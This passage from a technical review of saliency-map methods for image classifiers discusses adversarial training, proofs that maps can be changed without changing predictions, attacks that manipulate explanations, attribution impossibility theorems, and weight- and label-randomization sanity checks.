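| Change in map relative to change in class scores (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps clearly sparser on the two datasets with small images, but hardly sparser on Imagenette, where the attacks during training were much weaker. It also made the maps more stable when the image contained random noise, and smoothing made them even more stable.

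The third row suggests that adversarial training made the maps less stable relative to the class scores, which Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi describe as a trade-off. Some of this may come from the measure. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training aims to keep small. It also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, which gives large values when many scores are close to zero, as in a sparse map. The ratio can therefore rise even if the map changes less.

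A pixel-removal test of faithfulness, in which higher scores are better, gave mixed results. Adversarial training alone raised the raw gradient's score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and left it at 0.13 on Imagenette. Adding smoothing helped most on Imagenette, where it raised the score to 0.19. These scores come from different networks, whose outputs may respond differently to missing pixels. No network had smoothing without adversarial training, so the experiment can't show the effect of smoothing alone.

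When the 65 people in the user study saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the one from adversarial training with smoothing easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the one from ordinary training. This is evidence that the cleaner maps are more plausible to people. However, they explain different networks from the ordinary map, and on Imagenette the network with smoothing was almost 30 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

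### Which observations separate the two readings

The noise in a raw gradient map comes from the network, not from an error in the calculation. Replacing the pooling layers, smoothing the ReLU or changing the training alters the noise, even though the saliency method stays the same. Filtering it out therefore removes real information about how the network responds to very small changes in the input.

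Untrained networks also produce grainy maps, with jumps at the same layers, so the grain isn't good evidence that a trained network has learned to rely on fine detail. A trained network's map mixes the effects of the pooling grid with those of whatever the network has learned, and its appearance doesn't show how much each contributes.

On CIFAR-10, an attack that followed the gradient reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 90.9% to 4.8% while changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack recomputed the gradient at each of its 40 steps and used all of the gradient's frequencies, so this result doesn't show that the grain in the first gradient predicts the effect of the whole change.

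A better test would change the image along only the high-frequency part of its gradient, in steps of increasing size, and compare the network's score with the linear prediction. The grain would be useful information if the prediction stayed accurate for changes large enough to matter to the user. If the prediction failed almost immediately, as in the one-pixel example, a map of larger effects should leave the grain out. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered gradients in *Saliency Strikes Back* is the closest to this test, and its results favour leaving the grain out for the changes it examined. In the BlockMNIST dataset, part of each image carries no class information by design, so the dataset can be used to check whether the saliency scores lie in the right region at all.

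## Limits shown by proof and by manipulation

The grainy texture of a raw gradient map comes from the network, but in other cases a map can change completely while the prediction stays the same, because predictions do not determine gradients.

### A free function in the class scores

The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

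$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_c.$$

However, the gradient of every class score changes by $\nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that $g$ can be any function, so the raw gradient map can take any form without changing any prediction.

In the small network, let $g = 10x_2$. Adding it takes one extra hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with a weight of 10 to both classes. At $(1, 0.5)$ the two scores rise from 4 and 3.5 to 9 and 8.5, and the first class keeps its probability of about 0.62. The gradient of its score changes from $(5, -4)$ to $(5, 6)$, so pixel 2 now has the larger derivative, and its sign has flipped. Gradient times input changes from $(5, -2)$ to $(5, 3)$.

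Srinivas and Fleuret count Grad-CAM and their own FullGrad among the methods that rely on individual class scores. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly limit $g$, the function added equally to every class score. The proof shows what the maps could look like, but not that ordinary training adds a large $g$.

### The classifier as a density model

If the gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they look structured in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation treats the classifier as if it also contained a model of what images look like. Define a joint probability density of images and classes by

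$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax, so the definition agrees with the classifier. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x).$$

On this reading, a raw gradient map shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of class $c$ according to the implicit density. These need not be the changes that separate $c$ from other classes, because adding $g$ changes the density without changing the classification.

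Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look structured when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training objective called score matching, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{trace}(\nabla^2 S_c) + \tfrac12\lVert\nabla S_c\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

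This objective is smallest when the gradients match those of the real log density. The first term favours peaks of the density at real images, and the second keeps the slope there small. The researchers trained another network with the first term pushed in the opposite direction, and a third with only a penalty on large gradients. To compare the networks' densities, they changed random inputs step by step to raise a class score, then checked how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

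| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

Networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty gave cleaner maps, which were also better at identifying pixels whose removal did not lower accuracy. Reversed score matching gave the worst maps. Gradients from the two improved networks even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

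The experiment shows that training can change the maps a great deal with a modest loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence for the density explanation. The gradient penalty has no density objective, yet it produced the most recognizable images, so smoothing in general may be responsible. The ordinary network also assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its density follows the data. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training would make the network's density match that of the data.

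Their interpretation also affects tests that remove pixels. Removing pixels changes a class score by the logarithm of the ratio of two implicit densities, so they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Does explaining the probability help?

The gradient of a probability depends only on differences between class gradients, so $\nabla g$ cancels. In the small network, the difference is $(5,6) - (5,9) = (0,-3)$, the same as before the shift. Subtracting the average class score before the backward pass would also remove $g$.

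A weaker problem remains. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss. The ripple can dominate the derivatives, as it did in the one-pixel example. Unlike the shift, it slightly changes the predictions, and the new gradient is correct for the altered network.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone who controls a network's training can choose much of its saliency map without changing its predictions on real images. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. The paper applies a theorem from differential geometry, which says that a function fixed on such a subset can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen derivatives at right angles to the subset. For example, suppose that a corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every image. Adding 100 times the pixel's value to one class score changes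 no prediction on real images, but it raises the score's derivative with respect to that pixel by 100. The gradient of the class probability changes too.

Even without manipulation, networks that perform well can produce different maps. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of electrocardiogram classifiers, networks trained from different random seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks did not compute exactly the same function, so each map may be right for its own network, but a single map would then be poor evidence about the disease or the data.

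### Shifting every pixel by a constant

A change in how software encodes the image can also alter a map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant array $m$ to every image and correct the biases of the first layer:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

All the activations stay the same, and so do the output and its gradient. In the small network, adding 1 to both pixels changes the image to $(2, 1.5)$ and the biases of the hidden units from $(0, -1, 0)$ to $(-1, -3, 0)$. The score is still 4 and the raw gradient is still $(5, -4)$, but gradient times input goes from $(5, -2)$ to $(10, -6)$. The new products happen to add up to the score, while the old ones added up to 3, but this match doesn't show that the shifted encoding is better.

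Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a fully connected MNIST network, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. Raw gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and the z-rule did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, whose pixel values shift with the encoding, but not when the baseline was all zeros. SmoothGrad gave identical maps when the method it averaged did, and not otherwise.

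They then chose the shift so that gradient times input would show a hand-drawn cat as the explanation of a digit:

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial S/\partial x} - x.$$

Here $\hat s$ is the desired map, and the division is pixel by pixel. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, and the cat still appeared. It also appeared with integrated gradients, even with a black baseline, because the shift, unlike the baseline, varied from pixel to pixel.

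The failures occur because the baseline stays at zero when the encoding changes. On MNIST, zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps measure contributions against different references. Shifting the baseline with the images would remove the disagreement. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data to undo the shift would also remove it for many methods, but would not protect against every transformation.

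Raw gradients can also change with the input encoding. Doubling the red input values and halving the first layer's red weights leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the derivatives with respect to the red values. Gradient times input does not change in this case.

### Images altered to change the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed the image but not the network. Their attacks alter each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ to change the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. One version lowers the share of total saliency on the pixels that originally scored highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates the map on a chosen region. Each attack takes 300 small steps, which require the derivative of the map. Because this derivative is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, the attack computes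 the steps on a smoothed copy of the network, then tests the altered image on the original network.

Raw gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were all vulnerable to attack in a test on 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. Integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate. In one example, the attack shifted the maps' highlighting from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

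Random noise is more worrying for ordinary users, since it can occur without an attacker. Randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. But those pixels are only about 2% of the image, and the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by the Hessian $H$ of the score, since a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$. For a model with one unit, $S = q(w^\top x)$, the relative change in each pixel's derivative is

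$$\frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta.$$

With $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the product $w^\top\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which can grow with the number of pixels even if the Euclidean length of $w$ is fixed. This fits their finding that the small CIFAR-10 images were more robust than ImageNet images. However, the relative change is the same for every pixel in this model, so the normalized maps they compare would not change. The highlights can move only if the model has several units that respond to different pixels.

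Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced a map of their choice. If $M$ is the map, $M^t$ the target and $f$ the network's output, their attack minimizes

$$\lVert M(x') - M^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2$$

over the altered image $x'$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the output must stay the same. As targets, they used the maps of other, randomly chosen photographs. They tested 100 images per method on VGG16, with raw gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, the z+ rule and PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data. The altered maps closely resembled the targets for all six. No label changed, and the median change in the outputs was of the order of 0.001.

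Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule are on this list even though their maps barely depend on the class.

### Curvature and a smoothing defence

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the surface formed by all images with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so an attacker who moves the image along it keeps the output constant while the gradient changes direction. The more sharply the surface curves, the faster the direction changes. On a circle of radius $r$, for example, moving a distance $d$ along the circle turns the perpendicular by $d/r$ radians.

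For networks that use the smoothed ReLU with sharpness $\beta$, they prove that the gradient $n$, scaled to length 1, obeys

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x') \le \beta\,C\,d(x,x').$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The proof requires the gradient's length to stay above a minimum. A ReLU network's surfaces have sharp edges instead of curves, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so there is no bound. The result limits how much an attack can change a smooth network's saliency map, but $C$ may be large, and the distance along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between two similar images.

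Since the bound shrinks with $\beta$, they propose computing the map on a copy of the network whose ReLUs are smoothed with $\beta$ around 1. The original network still makes the predictions, and the map needs only one forward and one backward pass. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes.

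For a single ReLU unit, they prove that this smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and bell-shaped noise. In the saturation example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, smoothing with $\beta = 1$ changes the derivative at $x = 2$ from 0 to about 0.27. The smoothed map is harder to manipulate partly because it no longer shows the original network's sensitivity.

### Is a changed map wrong?

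Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a successful attack does not mean the saliency method is broken. The raw gradient map is correct for both images, and the maps differ because the network responds differently to small changes to each.

The small network shows the same thing. At $(0.3, 0.59)$ the score is 0.61 and the gradient is $(4, -1)$. At $(0.3, 0.61)$ the score is 0.62, and the gradient is $(-2, 2)$ because the first hidden unit has switched off. Both gradients are exact, but both components change sign while the score changes by only 0.01.

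This reply is right about sensitivity to very small changes. It doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide which part of a scan led to the diagnosis, since the maps for two scans that look identical could highlight different places. It also doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the z+ rule, which do not compute the network's sensitivity. For the truck, covering the cloud would show whether the new map applies to changes that a person could see. If the score stayed the same, the map would be correct only for changes too small to matter to most users.

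### An impossibility theorem for contributions

Methods that divide up the score have a different limit, which holds without any manipulation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider all methods that are complete and linear. The reference used to define completeness can be the output at one baseline or the average output over several. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

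Suppose that a user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature changes slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. Two models with a single input show the difficulty:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The functions $f_A$ and $f_B$ both equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so a complete method must assign the input a contribution of 1 for each function. But at $x = 1$, $f_A$ has slope 1 and $f_B$ has slope −1.

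The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the image and any contribution, some model has both, because its output can vary between the image and the baseline so that the difference equals that contribution. If a rule uses only the contributions to detect a behaviour, its worst-case rate of correct detections therefore cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms. In the worst case, the rule does no better than guessing.

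The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones with the given local behaviour that are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Most methods are correct for linear models, which do not meet it.

Bilodeau and colleagues say that integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features, meet both conditions. Under the same definitions, the results for single-pass methods are mixed. The table lists each method's value at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0 for methods that need one.

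| Method | $f_A$ (rising) | $f_B$ (falling) | Under the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | −1 | no, not complete |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 | no, not complete when there are biases |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 1 | yes, if each feature has its own branch |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 3 | no, not complete |
| z+ rule | 1 | 1 | no, not linear |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | yes |

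DeepLIFT needs the qualification because its result depends on how a network computes a function. But in a network that uses only one pixel, it gives that pixel the whole difference in output, which is all the counterexample requires. Gradient times input is complete in ReLU networks without biases, but those networks cannot bend between zero and the image as $f_B$ does, so they do not meet the theorem's condition on the models. The z-rule, with biases counted as inputs, behaves the same way. Grad-CAM is not complete in general either. A method outside the theorem can still perform poorly. Guided backpropagation, for example, gives its highest value to the model whose output is falling.

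Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the raw gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. How small the changes must be depends on the network, since a score can be flat at the image but rise a short distance away.

People use contributions to judge sensitivity, even if they were never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took SHAP-type values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem is about the worst case over all possible models, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. But for a simple family of one-input polynomials with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope more than a quarter of the time.

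They also tested convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tasks were to tell whether brightening a pixel would raise the output more than darkening it, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that pixel. The pixels changed by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, raw gradients and SmoothGrad all did about as well as guessing, so the raw gradient's guarantee for tiny changes gave it no visible advantage. The test used only 10 pixels in each of 20 images per network, and single pixels have so little effect that even smaller changes ran into rounding errors. On tabular data with few features, gradients sometimes did much better than guessing.

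Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. They calculate that if a 5% change in the pixels of a 10-pixel watermark changes the model's output by more than 1%, roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect this at least 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume models with many possible bends, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. One number per feature cannot represent these functions, but scores for groups of features can. For images, this favours scoring regions over separate pixels.

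## Tests that randomize the network or its labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels. Both then compare the new map with the original. If the map stays the same, it can't explain anything the network learned.

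### How the tests work

The main version of the weight test, cascading randomization, starts at the layer that produces the class scores. The experimenter gives that layer new random weights, makes a new map for the same image, then moves down to the next layer and repeats until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

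For the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, so the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one of the same design trained on the real labels, the map can't explain how images relate to labels.

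The network for the ImageNet experiments was Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 steps. A small convolutional network and a fully connected one went through both tests on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures:

- the rank correlation between the pixel scores, with their signs
- the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps in small windows
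- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of a map.

They used the last two only for ImageNet. Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. To calibrate the measures, they compared raw gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four were very close to 0.

### Results by method

Randomizing the weights changed the raw gradient maps, and shuffling the labels changed them substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed in both tests, and their highlighted areas became more disconnected with shuffled labels.

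The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. Randomizing single layers also made almost no difference. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation approximately returns the image when the weights are random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps did change visibly, but most of a handwritten 0 still had positive scores.

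In maps made with gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a photographed bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on ImageNet, maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation stayed about equally similar to their originals after randomization, although Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. This may be because an enlarged Grad-CAM map hardly varies within the 5 × 5 pixel windows they used, so two such maps look alike in most windows even if they highlight different areas.

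### Why the signs matter

Gradient times input maps show some of the image's structure whatever the weights are, because pixels with the value 0 always score 0 and bright pixels tend to get scores of large magnitude. Randomizing the weights mainly scrambles the signs of the scores.

Take an image of six pixels, three of them black. The table gives the products for the other three before and after randomization.

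| | Pixel value 0.3 | Pixel value 0.6 | Pixel value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, trained network | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Derivative, random network | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, random network | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Over all six pixels, the rank correlation between the two maps is −0.03 with signs and exactly 1 without them.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured both effects for integrated gradients on MNIST in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives them all a score of 0 for any network. With that many shared zeros, the rank correlation between two maps' absolute scores is about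 0.98 even if the remaining scores are unrelated.

Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by the image. When they multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors, the absolute values of the products had an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks dropped to 0, even with the black pixels included.

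Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the multiplication by the input. Without it, integrated gradients maps for an Inception network looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the full version. DeepLIFT without its final multiplication was also sensitive to the weights. In a language model, integrated gradients changed quickly with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to summing the scores within each word's representation, which lets positive and negative values cancel. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the structure comes from the input.

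A black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline, so maps of contributions should share zeros at black pixels. The high correlation between absolute values is therefore poor evidence that gradient times input does not depend on the weights. It does show that an unsigned heat map can look convincing when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

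### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a trained network or labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. Measured by SSIM, the closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least in the randomization tests.

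They show how a convolutional network can produce edges without any training, using a network with one 3 × 3 filter whose score is the sum of all its ReLU outputs. With the notation used earlier for convolution, the derivative with respect to pixel $q$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x(q)} = \sum_d w(d)\,\mathbb{1}[z(q-d) > 0].$$

The raw gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions over that pixel are active. In a uniform area, either all nine are active or none are, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some positions are active and others aren't, so the value changes. The raw gradient therefore outlines edges in this network even if the filter is random.

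The comparison with edge maps is good evidence against judging saliency maps by eye. An edge map of a bird highlights the bird, so someone who expects the network to use the bird will mistake the edges for an explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence about any particular method, because a network may rely on edges, and a faithful map of that network would also look like an edge map. Randomization tests are needed to distinguish such a map from one that shows edges regardless of what the network has learned.

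### Tasks in which the map ought to change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tests used images that contain little except the object being classified. An MNIST image holds one digit on an empty background, so even a random network responds mainly to the digit, which is also what the trained network's map should highlight. The maps from the two networks can then agree because of the images, regardless of the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

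They describe this as confounding, a term from causal inference. The task determines both the images and what the trained network learns, so a comparison on one task can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the task. Their corrected version averages over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(M(x; f_t) - M(x; f')\bigr)\,\Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $M(x; f_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $M(x; f')$ is the map from a random network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero, the map depends on the weights.

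Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should respond to different places:

- They deleted the lower half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
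- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

In the examples, guided backpropagation passed all three tests. For a picture of an espresso next to one of a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from an ImageNet network not trained on the pairs covered both pictures. Raw gradients gave the same result on the tasks with several objects, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other.

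The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. The original finding still holds for ordinary digits, where the method's maps hardly change, and averaging in a second task doesn't alter that result.

The paired images also do not test class sensitivity. All the possible labels belong to the first group, so a map that highlights the espresso is right for any of the five classes. The result is therefore compatible with Sixt and colleagues' theorem about converging backward passes, because such a pass can converge to the same direction for every class in one network and to a different direction in another network.

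### Noise gets the best score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that maps should depend on the weights but reject using the test to rank methods. Several of them, including Binder, had developed relevance propagation, some forms of which rank poorly on the test. They began by observing that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than raw gradients under randomization but better in tests that blurred parts of the image.

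Part of their explanation concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, the factor is then about 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, one with zero covariance gets the lowest expected SSIM, which counts as the best result.

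A method that ignored the image and the network and drew fresh noise every time would do extremely well on these tests. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues implies this too, since random noise scored close to 0 on all four of their measures. Raw gradients get some of their advantage this way because their maps are grainy. The score can't distinguish changes caused by the weights from noise that the map would contain anyway.

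### What survives randomization from the top

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly while the lower layers keep their trained weights. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the layers above them, which are randomized. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG16 above its twelfth layer, relevance propagation still gave little relevance to the surface of a lake, to skin and to grass, and still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face.

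Networks with skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because part of it bypasses the random layer. Binder and colleagues randomized individual convolutional layers in ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. If randomizing a layer barely changes the output, it is correct for the saliency map to barely change too.

A further argument applies to all ReLU networks. Suppose that two groups of units feed one unit in a random layer, and that every activation in the strong group is at least $K$ times every activation in the weak group. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

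$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}\Bigr).$$

With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, the bound is about 3%. The areas that activated the last trained layer most strongly will therefore usually dominate the output, and a map of contributions will highlight them again. However, the bound rises to 25% if weak units outnumber strong ones by 100 to 1, and the theorem covers only a single unit. Binder and colleagues rely on example maps to extend the conclusion to whole networks.

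These arguments explain why a map might change little early in the test, but they explain much less at the last step, when every layer is random and no trained $\phi$ remains. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even then, so starting the randomization at the top layer doesn't fully explain the method's failure in the original study. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score should serve only to detect whether randomization affects a map at all.

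### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. Their "smooth" version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and it randomizes the layers from the bottom up. On ImageNet, averaging considerably raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, which is a worse result on this test, but hardly affected guided backpropagation and the z+ rule.

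The averaging closed only a small part of the gap between methods. The largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. The smooth version also changes what the test measures, because averaging raw gradients over noisy copies turns them into SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing the noise may give unrepresentative results, since noisiness is arguably a property of the method.

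Their "efficient" version needs no similarity measure. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights have become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $\xi(\hat e)$ is the entropy of the random network's map. A rise in entropy from 2 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The idea is that there is less to explain in a random network, so its map should be less orderly.

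This version reversed part of the original ranking and put guided backpropagation above raw gradients and SmoothGrad. No method came first on every combination of network and dataset, and on some of them random scores ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε-rule by a small margin. Another weakness is that the entropy ignores where the scores are, so a map that moved from the dog to the sky would get a result of 0 if the values stayed the same. Guided backpropagation may rank higher only because a random network returns the whole image while a trained one returns mainly the edges.

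Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after slight changes to the image or the weights, and different results after drastic ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods. Each revised test scored higher in 12 of the 16, often only slightly, and none scored above 0.74. These scores measure consistency, so they can't show which ranking of the methods is right.

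Every method's output changed to some extent when the weights were randomized, so all of them passed Hedström and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the test. That includes guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had failed. The two results are compatible because Hedström and colleagues counted any change as a pass, while Adebayo and colleagues required a substantial one. Neither group derived a threshold from how much the network itself had changed.

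### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They compared guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on three detectors. For the weight test, they rated the maps of 15 images by eye on six criteria, such as whether a randomized network's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

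| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The averaged versions scored the same as the originals. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Fifteen images and ratings by eye are weak evidence for such a general claim. Their verdicts are also inconsistent, since they write that all the methods pass the weight test but also that Faster R-CNN fails it.

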